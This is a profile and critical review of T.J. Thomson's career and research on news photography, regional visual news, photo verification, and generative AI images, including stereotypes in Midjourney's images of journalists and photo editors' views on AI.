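# T.J. Thomson: from photojournalism to research on news images and generative AI

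## Who is T.J. Thomson, and how did a news photographer become an academic?

T.J. Thomson is an associate professor at RMIT University in Melbourne, Australia, where he teaches and studies visual communication. He worked in the United States as a news photographer and designer before he turned to research. Most of his published work since then is about news images: how photographers make them, how the people in them feel about being photographed, how audiences read them and, since 2023, what changes when software produces them. He holds a fellowship from the Australian Research Council (ARC), the federal agency that funds non-medical university research, and helps run a group at RMIT that studies news and technology.

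Photojournalism means reporting the news through photographs taken at the scene. Visual journalism also includes video, illustration, data graphics and page layout. Visual communication is the academic field that studies how people make, use and understand images of any kind. In the International Visual Literacy Association's member interview *Dr. T.J. Thomson*, Thomson defines visual literacy as the ability to make an image that does what its maker intended and to examine images critically. Generative visual AI is software, such as Midjourney, that makes or alters images in response to instructions, usually written ones.

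Much of the public record of Thomson's career consists of profiles that he or his employers wrote. A good part of that record can be checked against a student newspaper, a colleague's CV and announcements from prize-giving bodies.

### Student editor and freelance photographer

Thomson comes from Golden, Colorado, and earned a bachelor's degree in communication in 2013 from Chadron State College, in the Nebraska panhandle. He learned much of his trade at the college newspaper, The Eagle, which he edited from January 2010 until he graduated. The paper won the state student-press association's prize for overall excellence in each of his last three years there, according to its article *Former editor earns research award down under* (2019). In the same article, the paper's adviser, Michael Kennedy, compared him to the Pied Piper. The Eagle is not a neutral source on its own former editor, but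 an outside association awarded the prizes.

Thomson's photographs earned two national or regional honors in 2013. The Great Plains Journalism Awards, which the Tulsa Press Club runs for eight states in the middle of the country, named him Student Photographer of the Year. The contest drew almost 800 entries across all categories, according to its chair, whom Thomson quotes on his Blink photographer's page, *TJ Thomson*. The Associated Collegiate Press also placed his pictures of two wildfires among the top ten in its national competition. In The Eagle's *Former Eagle staff member in the running for national award* (2013), Thomson said that stories from the panhandle were "no less worthy of being told" than those from bigger places. Nine years later, he won his largest individual grant for a project on much the same concern in regional Australia.

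By then he was already selling his work. Early in 2013 he founded a company, CENEVOX, to market his photography, and promised that it would document the news accurately and objectively. That year he also began working for Religion News Service, a news agency that covers religion. His biography there, Religion News Service's *T.J. Thomson*, lists the Omaha World-Herald, The Washington Post, the Associated Press and The Huffington Post among the outlets that published him. His later profile at QUT, his first Australian university, describes him as a freelancer for all four. The first description is safer, because a newspaper can publish a picture from an agency without hiring the photographer. His corporate clients included the hotel-booking company HotelTonight and QuickFire Networks, which Facebook bought in 2015.

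Thomson worked as a freelance photojournalist, and for most of that career he was also in graduate school. He finished his first degree in 2013, his master's in 2015 and his doctorate in 2018, and he was still working for Religion News Service as a doctoral student. The usual summary of his life, that he was a photojournalist before he entered academia, therefore overstates the break between the two.

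### Graduate school in Missouri

That school was the Missouri School of Journalism, at the University of Missouri in Columbia. The Eagle's *Former Eagle editor to be Homecoming DYA Award honoree* (2022) gives the dates of both graduate degrees. He also earned a graduate certificate in qualitative research, which relies more on interviews, observation and close reading than on counting. Much of his later work uses those methods.

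Thomson told the International Visual Literacy Association that he had long enjoyed the visual arts, got better at them through his work as a designer and visual journalist, and from there became interested in how audiences see images. *Improving media literacy to engage communities*, an Australian Academy of the Humanities article marking a prize he won in 2023, gives a more specific explanation for his change of career. As a photojournalist he wanted to show the world as it was, but people smiled, posed or tried to disappear when he pointed a camera at them. He grew curious about that reaction and began to study it.

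The second story comes from a prize announcement, but his early research supports it. His first listed papers, from 2016, deal with freelance photojournalists and the editors they rarely meet, and with how white photojournalists covered race during protests on his own campus in 2015. His dissertation, *In front of the lens* (2018), then directly studied the camera's effect on people. Thomson asked what people expect of the journalists who photograph them, how they experience being photographed, and how their sense of who they are and how they would like to look affect that experience. His approach was phenomenological, meaning that he tried to describe an experience as the person having it lives it. He observed photographers and their subjects without taking part, ran word-association exercises, interviewed subjects at length, and used "photo elicitation", in which the researcher shows people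 pictures and asks them to talk about them.

His years behind the camera gave him questions as well as access. In an interview for the American Press Institute's *How can photojournalists build trust through their work*, he said he had met, both as a journalist and as a researcher, a fair amount of confusion about whether photographers need permission to take pictures in public. (In general they do not, he explained, if the use is editorial.)

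Ryan J. Thomas, a scholar of journalism ethics who then taught at Missouri, sat on Thomson's dissertation committee and later became his main co-author on AI-generated images. The defence took place in April 2018, according to Thomas's CV, *Ryan J. Thomas Vita* (2026). Thomas had also reviewed Thomson's doctoral qualifying papers in 2016 and mentored him in 2017–18 as an apprentice instructor on a first-year course about journalism and democracy. Thomas does not list the dissertation among those he supervised, and the university's catalogue entry does not name a supervisor, so it is unclear who supervised it.

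### Brisbane, 2018 to 2023

Thomson moved to Australia almost immediately. In June 2018 he became a lecturer in visual media at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane. He also joined its Digital Media Research Centre, where he later led the News, Media and Journalism Research Group.

In July 2019, about a year into his new job, the Journalism Education and Research Association of Australia and the Australian and New Zealand Communication Association named Thomson their Anne Dunn Scholar of the Year. The A$3,000 award, given in memory of an Australian broadcaster and media scholar, recognises excellent research on communication and journalism. Given the timing, it must have been largely for research he had done in Missouri. His first book, *To See and Be Seen*, came out the same year and won the 2020 Diane S. Hope Book of the Year Award from a division of the National Communication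 Association, an American scholarly society. According to QUT, he was the first winner from an institution outside North America.

At QUT he also began to win large grants. He was a chief investigator, one of the researchers responsible, on a funded study connected with Australia's royal commission (a formal public inquiry) into the care of old people. In September 2022 the ARC gave him a Discovery Early Career Researcher Award (DECRA), a three-year fellowship for researchers near the start of their careers, worth A$454,386 (QUT, 2022). About 200 researchers across Australia shared more than A$85 million in that round, according to Deakin University's *Deakin early career researchers receive prestigious DECRA grants* (2022). That is roughly A$425,000 each, so his grant was of ordinary size for this competitive scheme.

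For his DECRA project, Thomson proposed to measure the quantity and quality of the visual material that regional news outlets publish in eight areas of Australia, with the aim of helping people there see themselves in their own news. He had done the groundwork with a small travelling fellowship in 2021, according to the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Improving media literacy in Australia*. The project's announced aims do not involve AI, and his work on AI-generated images developed alongside it.

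### Melbourne, and three fellowships abroad

In 2023 he took the DECRA to RMIT and remained an affiliate investigator at his old research centre. That August the Australian Academy of the Humanities, one of the country's four learned academies, gave him the Max Crawford Medal. The medal goes to early-career scholars whose research and publications help the public understand their discipline, and the Academy calls it Australia's most prestigious award for achievement and promise in the humanities. The Academy singled out his efforts to build media literacy and to counter misinformation (false or misleading content spread without intent to deceive) and disinformation (such content spread deliberately to deceive). Those efforts included a fact-checking campaign with Tanya Notley, another media scholar, in partnership with the Australian Associated Press and Facebook.

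He made three research visits overseas in 2023 and 2024. The first was to the University of Nottingham Ningbo China, which had chosen him in 2019 as the first holder of a visiting fellowship, for a project on how social media affect news images. His staff profile, RMIT University's *Associate Professor T J Thomson*, dates the visit to 2023. The pandemic probably caused the delay, because China's borders were closed to most visitors for much of the time between.

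The other two visits were to Germany, and both were about AI. He was a fellow at the Weizenbaum Institute, an internet research institute in Berlin, from 18 September to 10 November 2023, according to the institute's *Dr. T.J. Thomson*. There he began interviewing news editors about AI-generated images. From July to September 2024 he held a fellowship at the Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS) in Bochum, where he turned to what audiences think of AI in the news. His CAIS page, *Dr. TJ Thomson*, also helps clarify his rank.

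Several profiles from these years call him "Senior Lecturer (Associate Professor)", and The Eagle gave him both titles in 2022, though they describe the same job. Australian universities generally have five academic ranks: associate lecturer, lecturer, senior lecturer, associate professor and professor. American universities mostly have three, from assistant professor through associate professor to professor. An Australian senior lecturer is roughly equivalent to an American associate professor, so the title in brackets translates the rank for readers who know the American system. Thomson still used the bracketed form in his CV for CAIS, which lists a November 2024 talk as past and a February 2025 report as forthcoming. RMIT now lists him as an associate professor, one rank above senior lecturer in Australia, so he was promoted after late 2024, unless the title in his CV was out of date.

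RMIT also credits him with more than A$1.5 million in research funding. Three ARC grants make up about A$1.27 million of that. He held the DECRA alone and shared the other two, the aged-care grant and a A$507,970 project on media literacy, with other researchers. He is now vice-chair of the Visual Communication Studies Division of the International Communication Association, a large scholarly body, and is due to chair the division from 2027 to 2029.

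### The RMIT network and ADM+S

At RMIT, Thomson is one of five leads of the News, Technology and Society Network, a group of people from different disciplines who study journalism and new technology. Members train journalists, advise news organisations and write submissions to government. According to RMIT University's *News, Technology and Society Network (NTS)*, he shares responsibility for two of the network's four themes, one on news production and audiences and the other on news literacy and fact-checking. Some of his policy work is not about images. APO's *T.J. Thomson*, a page in an online collection of policy documents, includes a 2026 submission by researchers from RMIT and the University of Canberra on a draft Australian law about bargaining between digital platforms and news publishers. They wanted the law to cover AI platforms and to do more for smaller publishers.

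He is also based at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society, or ADM+S. Automated decision-making covers systems that make or shape decisions with little human involvement, such as which news a person sees or who receives a social service. According to UNSW's *ARC Automated Decision Making + Society*, the centre opened in 2020 with funding until 2027 and brings together lawyers, computer scientists, media scholars and others at eight universities.

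Thomson is an "affiliate" of the centre, a looser tie than the word "researcher" in some of his profiles might suggest. He takes part in the centre's research but is not one of its chief investigators. ADM+S's *ADMS Membership Policy* (2025) lists nine kinds of individual member and requires chief investigators to represent the administering university or one of the centre's nodes. Affiliates can come from elsewhere, and one of the six on a project with Thomson works at the University of Hong Kong. The starting date of his affiliation is uncertain. Campbell and Thomson (2023), in *ADM+S researcher awarded 2023 Max Crawford Medal*, gave him the title in August 2023, but his CV for CAIS dates the affiliation from 2024.

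ADM+S's *Dr TJ Thomson* lists him on two of the centre's "signature" projects. The first, ADM+S's *Critical Capabilities for Inclusive AI*, is about the skills people need if AI is to benefit everyone. Three professors at Swinburne University and RMIT lead the team, which is setting up a laboratory where members of the public and partner organisations can try out AI tools while researchers observe them. The team wants to develop a model of AI literacy, test it with particular groups, and find out whether the tools narrow or deepen existing digital inequalities. The partners include the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, the Australian Red Cross and the telecommunications company Telstra.

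The second project, ADM+S's *Generative Authenticity*, is closer to a problem he met as a photographer, which is how far viewers can trust a picture. Its researchers study what counts as authentic when software can produce convincing text, images and sound, in settings including news reporting, identity checks and everyday scams. They are also examining technical systems meant to certify content as genuine. According to QUT, they also ask how someone who has judged whether content is authentic should explain that judgement to the public, and what would make people believe it.

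## What do Thomson's books and earlier studies show about how news images are made and seen?

When Thomson began publishing, research on news pictures had concentrated on framing, meaning how a finished image presents its subject through who appears in it, the angle, and what the photographer left out. In *Beyond Framing* (2017), he and Keith Greenwood, a photojournalism scholar at Missouri, argued that this work had neglected the interaction between photographer and subject before the picture is taken, and that this interaction does just as much to determine how the picture looks.

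Thomson and Greenwood interviewed staff photojournalists at a daily community newspaper in the American Midwest and analysed their pictures. They identified 22 variables that affect how an image looks and why. The photographers had complete control over only two, partial control over 13 and none over the other seven. A scholar who treats every feature of a news photograph as the photographer's decision will therefore often be wrong. The count does not measure how much each variable matters, though, so the two that photographers fully control could matter more than several they cannot control.

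The paper draws on social constructionism, the theory that people create much of what they take for social reality by interacting. In line with this theory, Thomson and Greenwood concluded that people are most at ease with photographers who resemble them. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker because they interviewed the photographers but not the people in the pictures.

Thomson also published a study of finished images that year, with Gregory Perreault and Margaret Duffy. They compared more than 400 photographs of Pope Francis's 2015 visit to Cuba, taken for the Associated Press, Reuters and the Cuban agency Prensa Latina. The University of Missouri's *Cultural Backgrounds of Media Organizations Affect International News Coverage, Study Finds* (2017) reports that the two Western agencies placed the pope higher in the frame than Cuban politicians, while Prensa Latina showed them at the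 same height. Prensa Latina photographed almost only his meetings with dignitaries. Reuters, and to a lesser degree the Associated Press, also photographed ordinary people, such as shop owners hanging posters of the pope.

Thomson's claim that the camera angles are "direct evidence" of the values in each photographer's background is too strong, for reasons given in *Beyond Framing* itself. An angle can depend on where officials let a photographer stand, and a state agency's photographers may well have had different access and instructions. Prensa Latina was also both the only Cuban outlet and the only state-controlled one in the comparison, so the study cannot separate the effect of national culture from that of government control. It does establish that the three agencies showed their readers noticeably different portrayals of the visit.

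### The people in front of the lens

Thomson's dissertation, published in March 2019 as the monograph *In Front of the Lens*, added the perspective of the people being photographed, which *Beyond Framing* lacked. His first book, *To See and Be Seen* (2019), included that research in a wider account of how places, personalities and newsroom habits shape news images. According to QUT, the book draws on 68 visual journalists and photo editors in more than eight countries, 50 people who had featured in the news, more than 4,500 images and more than 100 events.

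The fieldwork for the monograph was narrower. A digital news outlet in a Midwestern city gave Thomson access to its assignment schedule and picture archive. He attended 10 events the outlet planned to cover and did 41 interviews, according to NewsLab, a website that summarises journalism research. The book's 50 subjects presumably include most or all of the people he interviewed. In an article for the journalism institute Poynter (2020), Thomson wrote that he spent nearly six months watching journalists at work. He waited until the images were published before he approached the people named in the captions, so the prospect of an interview was unlikely to change how they behaved on the day, and they could react to the published picture. But this left out people the captions did not name, who may have the most reason to feel that a photographer used them as background.

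Thomson listed six expectations for the American Press Institute. People wanted photographers to:

- blend into the background
- interact with them, often by talking
- ask permission
- treat them with respect
- publish something whenever an interaction had taken place
- put them at ease

NewsLab's list, taken from the monograph, is slightly different. It includes an accurate rendering of the scene and a picture of everyone involved in a group effort, but omits putting people at ease. The number six therefore depends on how Thomson sorted his interviews, and another researcher might have arrived at a different number.

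People most valued a photographer who did not intrude, followed by one who talked with them in depth. A photographer could do both by talking before or after the event and keeping out of the way during it. But a fifth of the sample had no contact with the journalist, and a quarter said the journalist asked only for their name. One of them told Thomson, "I'm there but I'm not there," because a name alone did not connect that person to the group in the picture.

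The people photographed mostly wanted the published pictures to show the scene accurately. Only one said that photographers should make attractive images. Thomson has told journalists that their behaviour mattered more to subjects than how the pictures looked, yet the abstract of *In front of the lens* describes subjects as more concerned with outcome than with process. Both can be true if "outcome" means whether a picture appeared and whether it was fair. Several people said the published image or the publicity was the best part of the experience, and one had forwarded the picture to family and friends.

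A 45-year-old park development supervisor for a city government had a more mixed reaction. He had met members of the public at an event and shown them a map. Many people stood around him, but the photographer chose an angle and a focal length (which governs how much of a scene the lens takes in) that made him look nearly alone with his map in the published picture. "It almost looks like it was a one-on-one meeting," he told Thomson. Nothing in the picture was false. Journalists fill the frame because a large, clear subject has more impact, but in doing so here, the photographer cut out the public, which mattered most to the supervisor.

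Thomson makes the same point with the toppling of Saddam Hussein's statue in Baghdad's Firdos Square. Tight shots made the square look packed, while wider ones showed that most of it was empty. He suggests that news outlets publish several pictures of an event, or explain in the caption any conditions or technical choices that could mislead. His recommendations are sensible. The supervisor's complaint needs some care as evidence, though, because a city official has his own reasons for wanting to appear in front of a large crowd.

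Other people complained about misspelled names, wrong names and photographers who distracted them. Some disliked how they looked in the pictures. "I always look heavier than I think I look," one man said. People who had appeared in the news before expected more of journalists and found the experience more routine, and most felt more comfortable in a group than alone. Older people worried more about privacy. One retired school administrator raised it after being photographed for a story about a coffee shop's 25th anniversary.

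Fewer than one in ten of the events Thomson observed were potentially controversial, so his findings describe people at community events much better than people photographed after an accident or a death. Interviews also cannot show that the additional conversation Thomson recommends produces better pictures. To test that, a researcher would have to vary how photographers behave, or at least compare pictures made with and without conversation.

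The monograph appeared with two commentaries, by the scholars Julianne Newton and Martin Smith-Rodden. The book won the 2020 Diane S. Hope award, whose reviewers called it "a signature achievement". In *Visual Communication Quarterly*, Erik Palmer of Southern Oregon University thought scholars would gain most from its "remarkably diverse and creative application of method" and from Thomson's detailed descriptions of how he worked. In the *International Journal of Press/Politics*, Katharina Lobinger, a visual communication scholar in Switzerland, recommended it to practitioners as well. These remarks come from extracts used to sell the book, so they are the favourable parts of the reviews.

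### How the news pictured aged care

At QUT, Thomson studied the portrayal of older people, who seldom appear in the news as individuals. Thomson worked with the design scholars Evonne Miller and Jen Seevinck, the poet and aged-care advocate Sarah Holland-Batt, and Sam Regi, a master's student, to examine coverage of the royal commission into aged care that Australia set up in 2018. According to *Call for more humane media portrayal of older people* (Hartevelt, 2022), the team analysed more than 500 articles from 13 news outlets, published between the calling of the commission and four weeks after the government's response in May 2021.

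QUT's *Realistic, nuanced images of ageing and aged care need media representation* explains that the team looked for symbolic annihilation, media scholars' term for when the media leave a group out or show too little of it. They found that 20 per cent of the images were stock photographs, generic pictures that an outlet buys from a library, which often gave little context. The coverage tended to show older people as ill, as victims or as a burden. Thomson (2022) noted in *Composite image of aged care coverage in Australia from 2018-21* that journalists also used "disembodied" images, which show part of a person, most often aged hands and wrinkled skin. The team wrote a guide to help journalists do better.

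An analysis of published images cannot explain why editors chose them. Some residents of aged-care homes cannot give consent, and for part of this period the pandemic kept visitors out. A picture that shows only an older person's hands may make that person invisible, but it may also protect their privacy. To learn the reason for a given picture, the researchers would have needed to interview photographers and editors, much as Thomson had done in Missouri.

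### A handbook for the field

Thomson's next large project was a survey of research on visual journalism, which he edited with Nicole Dahmen, a professor of journalism at the University of Oregon. *The Routledge Companion to Visual Journalism* (Dahmen and Thomson, 2026) has 524 pages and 40 numbered chapters, which the editors commissioned from scholars in many countries. It came out in 2025 with a 2026 copyright date. Its publisher calls it the first collection of its kind.

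Ten of the book's chapters deal with newsroom practices, including generic images and picture editing in a crisis, and nine with theory and ethics. Eight are about how news pictures represent people, including women, politicians and people with disabilities. Nine cover technologies and forms such as drones, data graphics and virtual reality. Greenwood wrote the opening chapter, on the history of visual news.

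In their introduction, the editors discuss what counts as visual journalism, what forms and structures it has, and how these have changed, looking at it "from above and below". In the final chapter, which they also wrote, they discuss method and propose principles and "provocations" for future research.

Only three of the 40 chapters are in the section on audiences. They cover visual framing, the effects of images, and eye-tracking, which uses a device to record where people look. Thomson's next book was about audiences.

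### Regional audiences

*Everyday Visual News* (Thomson and Anderson, 2027) examines how audiences respond to the pictures in their local news. Thomson wrote it with Rachael Anderson, a journalism researcher at RMIT. Routledge scheduled the 140-page book for August 2026, although its copyright date is 2027. It draws on interviews with journalists and more than 100 community members, photo-ranking exercises, diaries and "photo voice", in which people take pictures to show a researcher what matters to them. In an endorsement for the publisher, Mary Angela Bock, a University of Texas scholar who also wrote a chapter for the *Companion*, says the book's central argument is about how visual news connects people to a place and to each other. The other endorsement is from Kristy Hess, a scholar of local news at Deakin University who has written with both authors.

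The book belongs to the research on regional news that Thomson planned for his ARC fellowship, which began in 2023. QUT's *Evaluating and bolstering the quality of local visual news in regional Australia* describes a plan to analyse the images that eight outlets publish, watch their journalists at work, and compare the results with what each community wants. The published studies do not fully make that comparison. Thomson, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Local Visual News Presentation and Sourcing Practices*, covered four outlets. They found far more photographs than video, and 90 per cent of the visuals on social media had no credit. Readers could not tell whether an uncredited picture came from a reporter, a business or the police, who may each have different reasons for supplying it.

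Few of these newsrooms can have someone work only on pictures. Over 2024 and 2025, researchers on the regional project spent a combined 15 weeks observing six outlets and interviewed 13 of their journalists and editors. A reporter in an outback town of about 7,000 people took most of his pictures on his phone because he had no time to practise with the office camera. He said his paper did not need great pictures and that a photo "just needs to be a photo".

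The audience studies give Thomson some support. In *I "like" that*, Thomson and Greenwood (2017) asked 30 people to rank news photographs from Instagram, then interviewed them about their choices. They used Q methodology, in which participants arrange a set of items in order and the researcher looks for groups of people with similar overall rankings. Most preferred portraits, travel pictures and images that were uplifting or funny. When Thomson and Anderson later asked regional audiences to sort photographs, people criticised pictures that contained little information, or that "told" rather than "showed". Earlier research led by Thomson also found that people generally consider pictures with faces more engaging, according to the University of Canberra's *Local news services need to adapt or face extinction* (2025). Ranking helps bring out people's reasons because they must choose between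 pictures. But the researcher selects the pictures, and people don't normally rank pictures when they read a newspaper.

A diary study comes closer to how people ordinarily read news. For *News Audience Experiences with Local Visual News*, Thomson and Anderson (2025) asked people across regional Australia to photograph or screenshot local news images they came across and found remarkable, and to explain why. They asked each person for seven entries, at most one a day. Some participants struggled to find enough remarkable images, so after eight months the researchers also accepted "interesting" or "surprising" ones. In all, 37 people aged 23 to 67 sent 257 entries.

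The most common reason, in 36.6 per cent of entries, was a personal connection, such as a familiar face, a building the person knew, or a murder trial a few minutes' walk from home. The way the outlet had presented the story accounted for 26.8 per cent, and the story's relevance to the community for 26.5 per cent. Only 7 per cent of entries were mainly about qualities of the image itself, such as its light, angle or timing. Another 3 per cent concerned friends, family or colleagues.

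Thomson and Anderson conclude that a picture's technical and aesthetic qualities seem to matter little to local audiences. They warn editors not to infer that any picture will do, since participants disliked stock photographs and pictures of places they could not recognise. But the 7 per cent figure can be interpreted in more than one way. One participant found every picture in the local paper technically and emotionally "terrible" and scanned them only for familiar people. If most of the pictures are dull, readers will seldom have reason to praise one for its beauty. The researchers also assigned each entry a single reason, so a striking photograph of a neighbour could count as personal or aesthetic but not both.

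The results on subject matter have a similar weakness, because the diary study did not measure how often each subject appeared in the news these people saw. Crime and justice made up 18.3 per cent of entries, ahead of nature and weather at 16.3 per cent and politics at 13.2 per cent. The authors suggest that small outlets consider these figures when deciding what to cover, but crime may lead the list because local papers print so much of it. The 37 volunteers, about two-thirds of them women and some recruited through journalists or advertisements in local news outlets, also cannot represent regional Australia as a whole.

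Photo voice avoids part of this problem, because participants can show what is missing from the news. In 360info's *The missing ingredients holding local news back*, Thomson and two University of Canberra researchers, Sora Park and Jee Young Lee, described a photo voice exercise in which they asked regional residents to photograph subjects that journalists ignored or covered badly. A common answer was local art and culture, which people thought the media neglected in favour of sport and politics. One parent sent a picture taken with their son in an art installation made of inflated plastic bags, and suggested that local media might likewise "show us something new".

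Residents in the wider project also said they wanted more positive news, whereas the diarists most often picked out crime. These findings are compatible because the diary recorded what caught people's attention, while the photographs recorded what they felt they lacked. Neither method can predict what they would read if their local paper printed more about art, so an editor would have to try it to find out.

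## How did Thomson's research turn to AI-generated images?

Thomson came to AI-generated images through his work on doctored photographs. In 2020 he published a review of how journalists check pictures from social media. His co-authors were Daniel Angus and Paula Dootson, who both taught at QUT, with Edward Hurcombe and Adam Smith. Most of the review's examples were old or altered photographs. During floods in Queensland in 2019, for instance, the broadcaster Nine News helped to spread a photograph of an alligator in Florida that was said to show a crocodile in the streets of Townsville.

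### Checking photographs

Journalists usually checked a picture with a reverse image search, which looks for other copies of it online. When QUT (2020) announced the study, Thomson explained that this method can't find the original if nobody has posted it. Journalists had caught the edits to a flattering photograph on Donald Trump's Facebook page in 2019 because the White House had put the original on Flickr. Flipping a picture from left to right could also make the search fail. Cameras store data about each photograph in the file, but Facebook and Twitter removed those data when people uploaded pictures. In a 2017 survey of more than 2,700 journalists and newsroom managers by the International Center for Journalists, only 11 per cent used tools for verifying social media content.

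Journalists lacked a quick way to find an edit in a picture with no known original. Computer scientists had several possible methods, and the review matched each to the kinds of forgery it could detect. One relies on how cameras record colour. Each point on the sensor measures a single colour, and software estimates the others from neighbouring points, which leaves a regular statistical pattern across the photograph. Pasting in part of another picture breaks the pattern. Another method looks for signs of a second compression in a JPEG file, which usually happens when a forger edits and saves it. But social media platforms also compress uploaded photographs, so this test would raise many false alarms on the pictures journalists most needed to check.

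Thomson and his co-authors proposed that software run a batch of these tests when a journalist finds a picture and again before publication, and refer suspect pictures to a journalist. They wanted the software to describe details a journalist could check, such as an inconsistent change of colour around a person's waist, and not just give a percentage.

The proposal mainly addressed altered photographs. An article for the public by Thomson, Angus and Dootson (2021) also gave an example of alteration, a video in which Joe Biden seemed to forget which state he was in. Someone had added signs for Tampa, Florida, to real footage of a rally in Minnesota. Text-to-image generators make the problem harder because their pictures have no original for a journalist to find.

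### Asking Midjourney for a journalist

Thomson's first study of an AI image generator was about stereotypes. Scholars had long examined how films and television portray reporters, and Thomson and Thomas (2023), in *What Does a Journalist Look like?*, treated Midjourney's images as another such portrayal. In August 2022 they entered seven job titles with no further description, and Midjourney returned four images for each. After a peer reviewer suggested checking whether the results were stable, they ran every prompt twice more in February 2023, for 84 images in all.

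| | Generic titles | Specialised titles |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | journalist, reporter, correspondent, the press | news analyst, news commentator, fact-checker |
| People in August 2022 | Almost all women | Women and men as analysts, wrinkled commentators, hardly anyone for "fact-checker" |
| Technology in August 2022 | Almost nothing digital | Microphones, screens and data displays |
| Men among the people shown, all rounds | 57.5% | 89% |

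In the first round, all four images for "journalist" showed a conventionally attractive woman on her own. Two of the four for "news commentator" showed a silver-haired man in a television studio. Across the three rounds, everyone had light skin and conservative clothes, and nobody had visible tattoos or piercings. Some men had wrinkles or grey hair, but there were no older women. Only three of more than 60 people smiled. The February images for the generic titles included at least five printing presses and a typewriter.

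Thomson and Thomas first noted whatever stood out, then analysed the images with visual social semiotics, a method for working out how a picture positions its viewer relative to the people in it. A person who looks straight out engages the viewer more than one who looks away. A close crop suggests intimacy, and a camera angle from above makes the subject seem less powerful. The "correspondent" mostly faced away with her features hidden, which by these rules made her an outsider. The researchers acknowledged that such readings are subjective, and a few are strained. For example, they compared blurred lettering in one image of "the press" to what a drunk person might see and connected it with journalists' reputation for drinking, but early image generators often garbled lettering whatever the subject.

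Thomson and Thomas described the results for general readers in an article for The Conversation, which ArtsHub republished as *Ageism, sexism and classism*. They listed seven biases: age, sex, race, class, conservative appearance, urban settings and outdated technology. Some of the article's claims go further than the paper. They write that the software put all the figures in cities, but most of the first "journalist" portraits had plain backgrounds. They also suggest that the images present less specialised work as a woman's domain. This matches the August 2022 results, but men made up more than half of the people for generic titles over all three rounds, so they must have been a clear majority in February. The gap between 57.5 and 89 per cent is a firmer finding.

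Midjourney had moved from version 3 to version 4 between the rounds, which probably explains much of the change. The company does not document its training images, so the researchers could not trace any bias to its source. Twelve images per title are also too few to give precise rates. The study is best read as a record of what two versions of one program produced by default in 2022 and 2023.

Later researchers found similar problems in other programs. *Forging the Future or Perpetuating the Past?* (Kempton, 2025) analysed several generators' pictures of different kinds of journalists and found sexist and racist tropes. This is the closest check on the original result because it examines the same subject using different software.

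*Pixels of Prejudice* (Elhosary, 2025), a study from City St George's, University of London, looked at AI images of the subjects journalists cover rather than of journalists themselves. It examined 1,200 images that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 made from 300 prompts on seven news topics, including poverty, migration and the Gaza war. The prompt "poor person" produced four distressed black men. Elhosary then asked for a "poor Western person", one of many follow-up prompts that tested whether different wording could correct a stereotype. Each topic began with only ten planned prompts, five of them neutral, so most of the 300 must have been follow-ups. The full set of images is therefore better evidence of how hard the stereotypes are to correct than of how often they appear unprompted.

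These studies make it unlikely that the bias was unique to Midjourney. But DALL-E 3 came out in 2023, and companies have replaced their image models several times since, so the percentages should not be applied to image generators in late 2026.

### What photo editors thought

Thomson next interviewed the people who decide which pictures a news outlet publishes. He worked with Thomas and with Phoebe Matich, a journalism researcher at QUT, and did the European interviews during his Berlin fellowship. *Generative Visual AI in News Organizations* (2024), which the three wrote together, draws on interviews with 20 photo editors or people in similar jobs at 16 organisations. According to AAP's *News outlets risk using fake photos without AI policies*, the organisations were in Australia, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Norway and Switzerland.

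The editors worried most that AI images would deceive people, even when an outlet is honest about them, because many people look at a picture without reading its caption. In Thomson (2024), a summary of the study for the trade body Digital Content Next, one editor expected a "shockingly large amount of people" to take a labelled AI image for a real one. Thomson told AAP that AI-generated scenes of the war in Gaza had appeared on the stock library Adobe Stock with no note of their origin, and that some Australian outlets had republished them.

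Another issue was jobs. Thomson said in a 2024 talk that a corporate Midjourney subscription cost about as much as three days' pay for a New York Times photojournalist, according to notes on snurb.info, the blog of media scholar Axel Bruns. One European editor thought that people who used AI tools well would take jobs from those who did not.

The third concern was copyright, since many companies had trained their generators on other people's pictures without paying them. Adobe and Getty said they had trained their generators on material they owned or had licensed, which lowered the legal risk but limited what the software could make. When asked for Donald Trump on the steps of the Supreme Court, Adobe's generator produced the building without Trump. It later emerged that Adobe had trained the generator partly on Midjourney images.

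Editors also worried that they could not always tell when a picture was synthetic, and that a mistake would damage their outlet's credibility. Stereotypes in the generated images added to that risk. One editor wrote a detailed prompt for a South Asian woman in a top and trousers, but the generator kept putting her in a sari.

Many said that generated images were "not welcome" as replacements for photojournalism. They were most comfortable with illustrations that nobody would mistake for photographs, particularly for subjects such as bitcoin, where stock pictures all look alike. They also accepted generated images for brainstorming, for mood boards to show a freelancer what an editor wants, and for scenes from before photography. Only a minority saw a chance to save money. One editor could imagine leaving simple jobs, such as objects against a white background, to software so that staff photographers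 could do more creative work.

Just over a third of the 16 organisations had a policy on AI images, according to RMIT University's *Australian media need generative AI policies to help navigate misinformation and disinformation*. Five barred staff from generating images, though three barred only photorealistic ones. Some others allowed AI images in stories about AI. Thomson found many of the policies he had seen too general and recommended specific rules for each medium, including images and video.

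The researchers did not recommend a total ban. Thomson argued that it would be almost impossible to enforce, put an outlet at a competitive disadvantage and deprive staff of useful tools, such as software that recognises objects in pictures and helps with captions. These are good arguments against banning all AI from a newsroom, but they have little force against the narrower rule that three of the outlets had already adopted, because an editor can refuse to publish generated photographs and still use AI to write captions. Either rule is hard to enforce, as the Gaza pictures show, but newsrooms keep their rules against doctored photographs even though some forgeries get through.

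The interviews give the reasons behind these views and policies, which few researchers had asked about at the time. But twenty interviews at prominent outlets cannot establish how common any of the views or policies were. Davis and Attard, who study AI in Australian newsrooms, count the project among a limited number of studies that cover Australia.

### Which fears are new?

In *Old Threats, New Name?*, Matich, Thomson and Thomas (2025) then questioned how much of the editors' anxiety was about AI. They ask whether each of three fears common in research on AI and news images is new: that the technology will spread misinformation, make news less objective and eliminate jobs. Their analysis is conceptual but also draws on dozens of interviews with people in the industry.

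According to QUT (2025), Matich and her co-authors argue that misinformation is dangerous because the brain uses shortcuts that lead viewers to take realistic pictures as real. They argue that news photographs owe much of their authority to the same habit. The Townsville alligator supports their argument, since a genuine photograph with a false location misled a broadcaster. But the danger can become much more serious now that false pictures are so easy to make. In 2020, a forger usually had to find a suitable photograph and alter it. With a generator, anyone can describe an event that never took place and have several pictures of it within a minute.

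On objectivity, the authors point out that technology, organisations and journalists' own ideas have always shaped news pictures. Thomson had found the same in *Beyond Framing*, where photographers had full control over little of how their pictures looked. But a generated picture need not record a real person, whereas even the misleading photograph of a city official apparently alone with his map recorded a man who had stood there.

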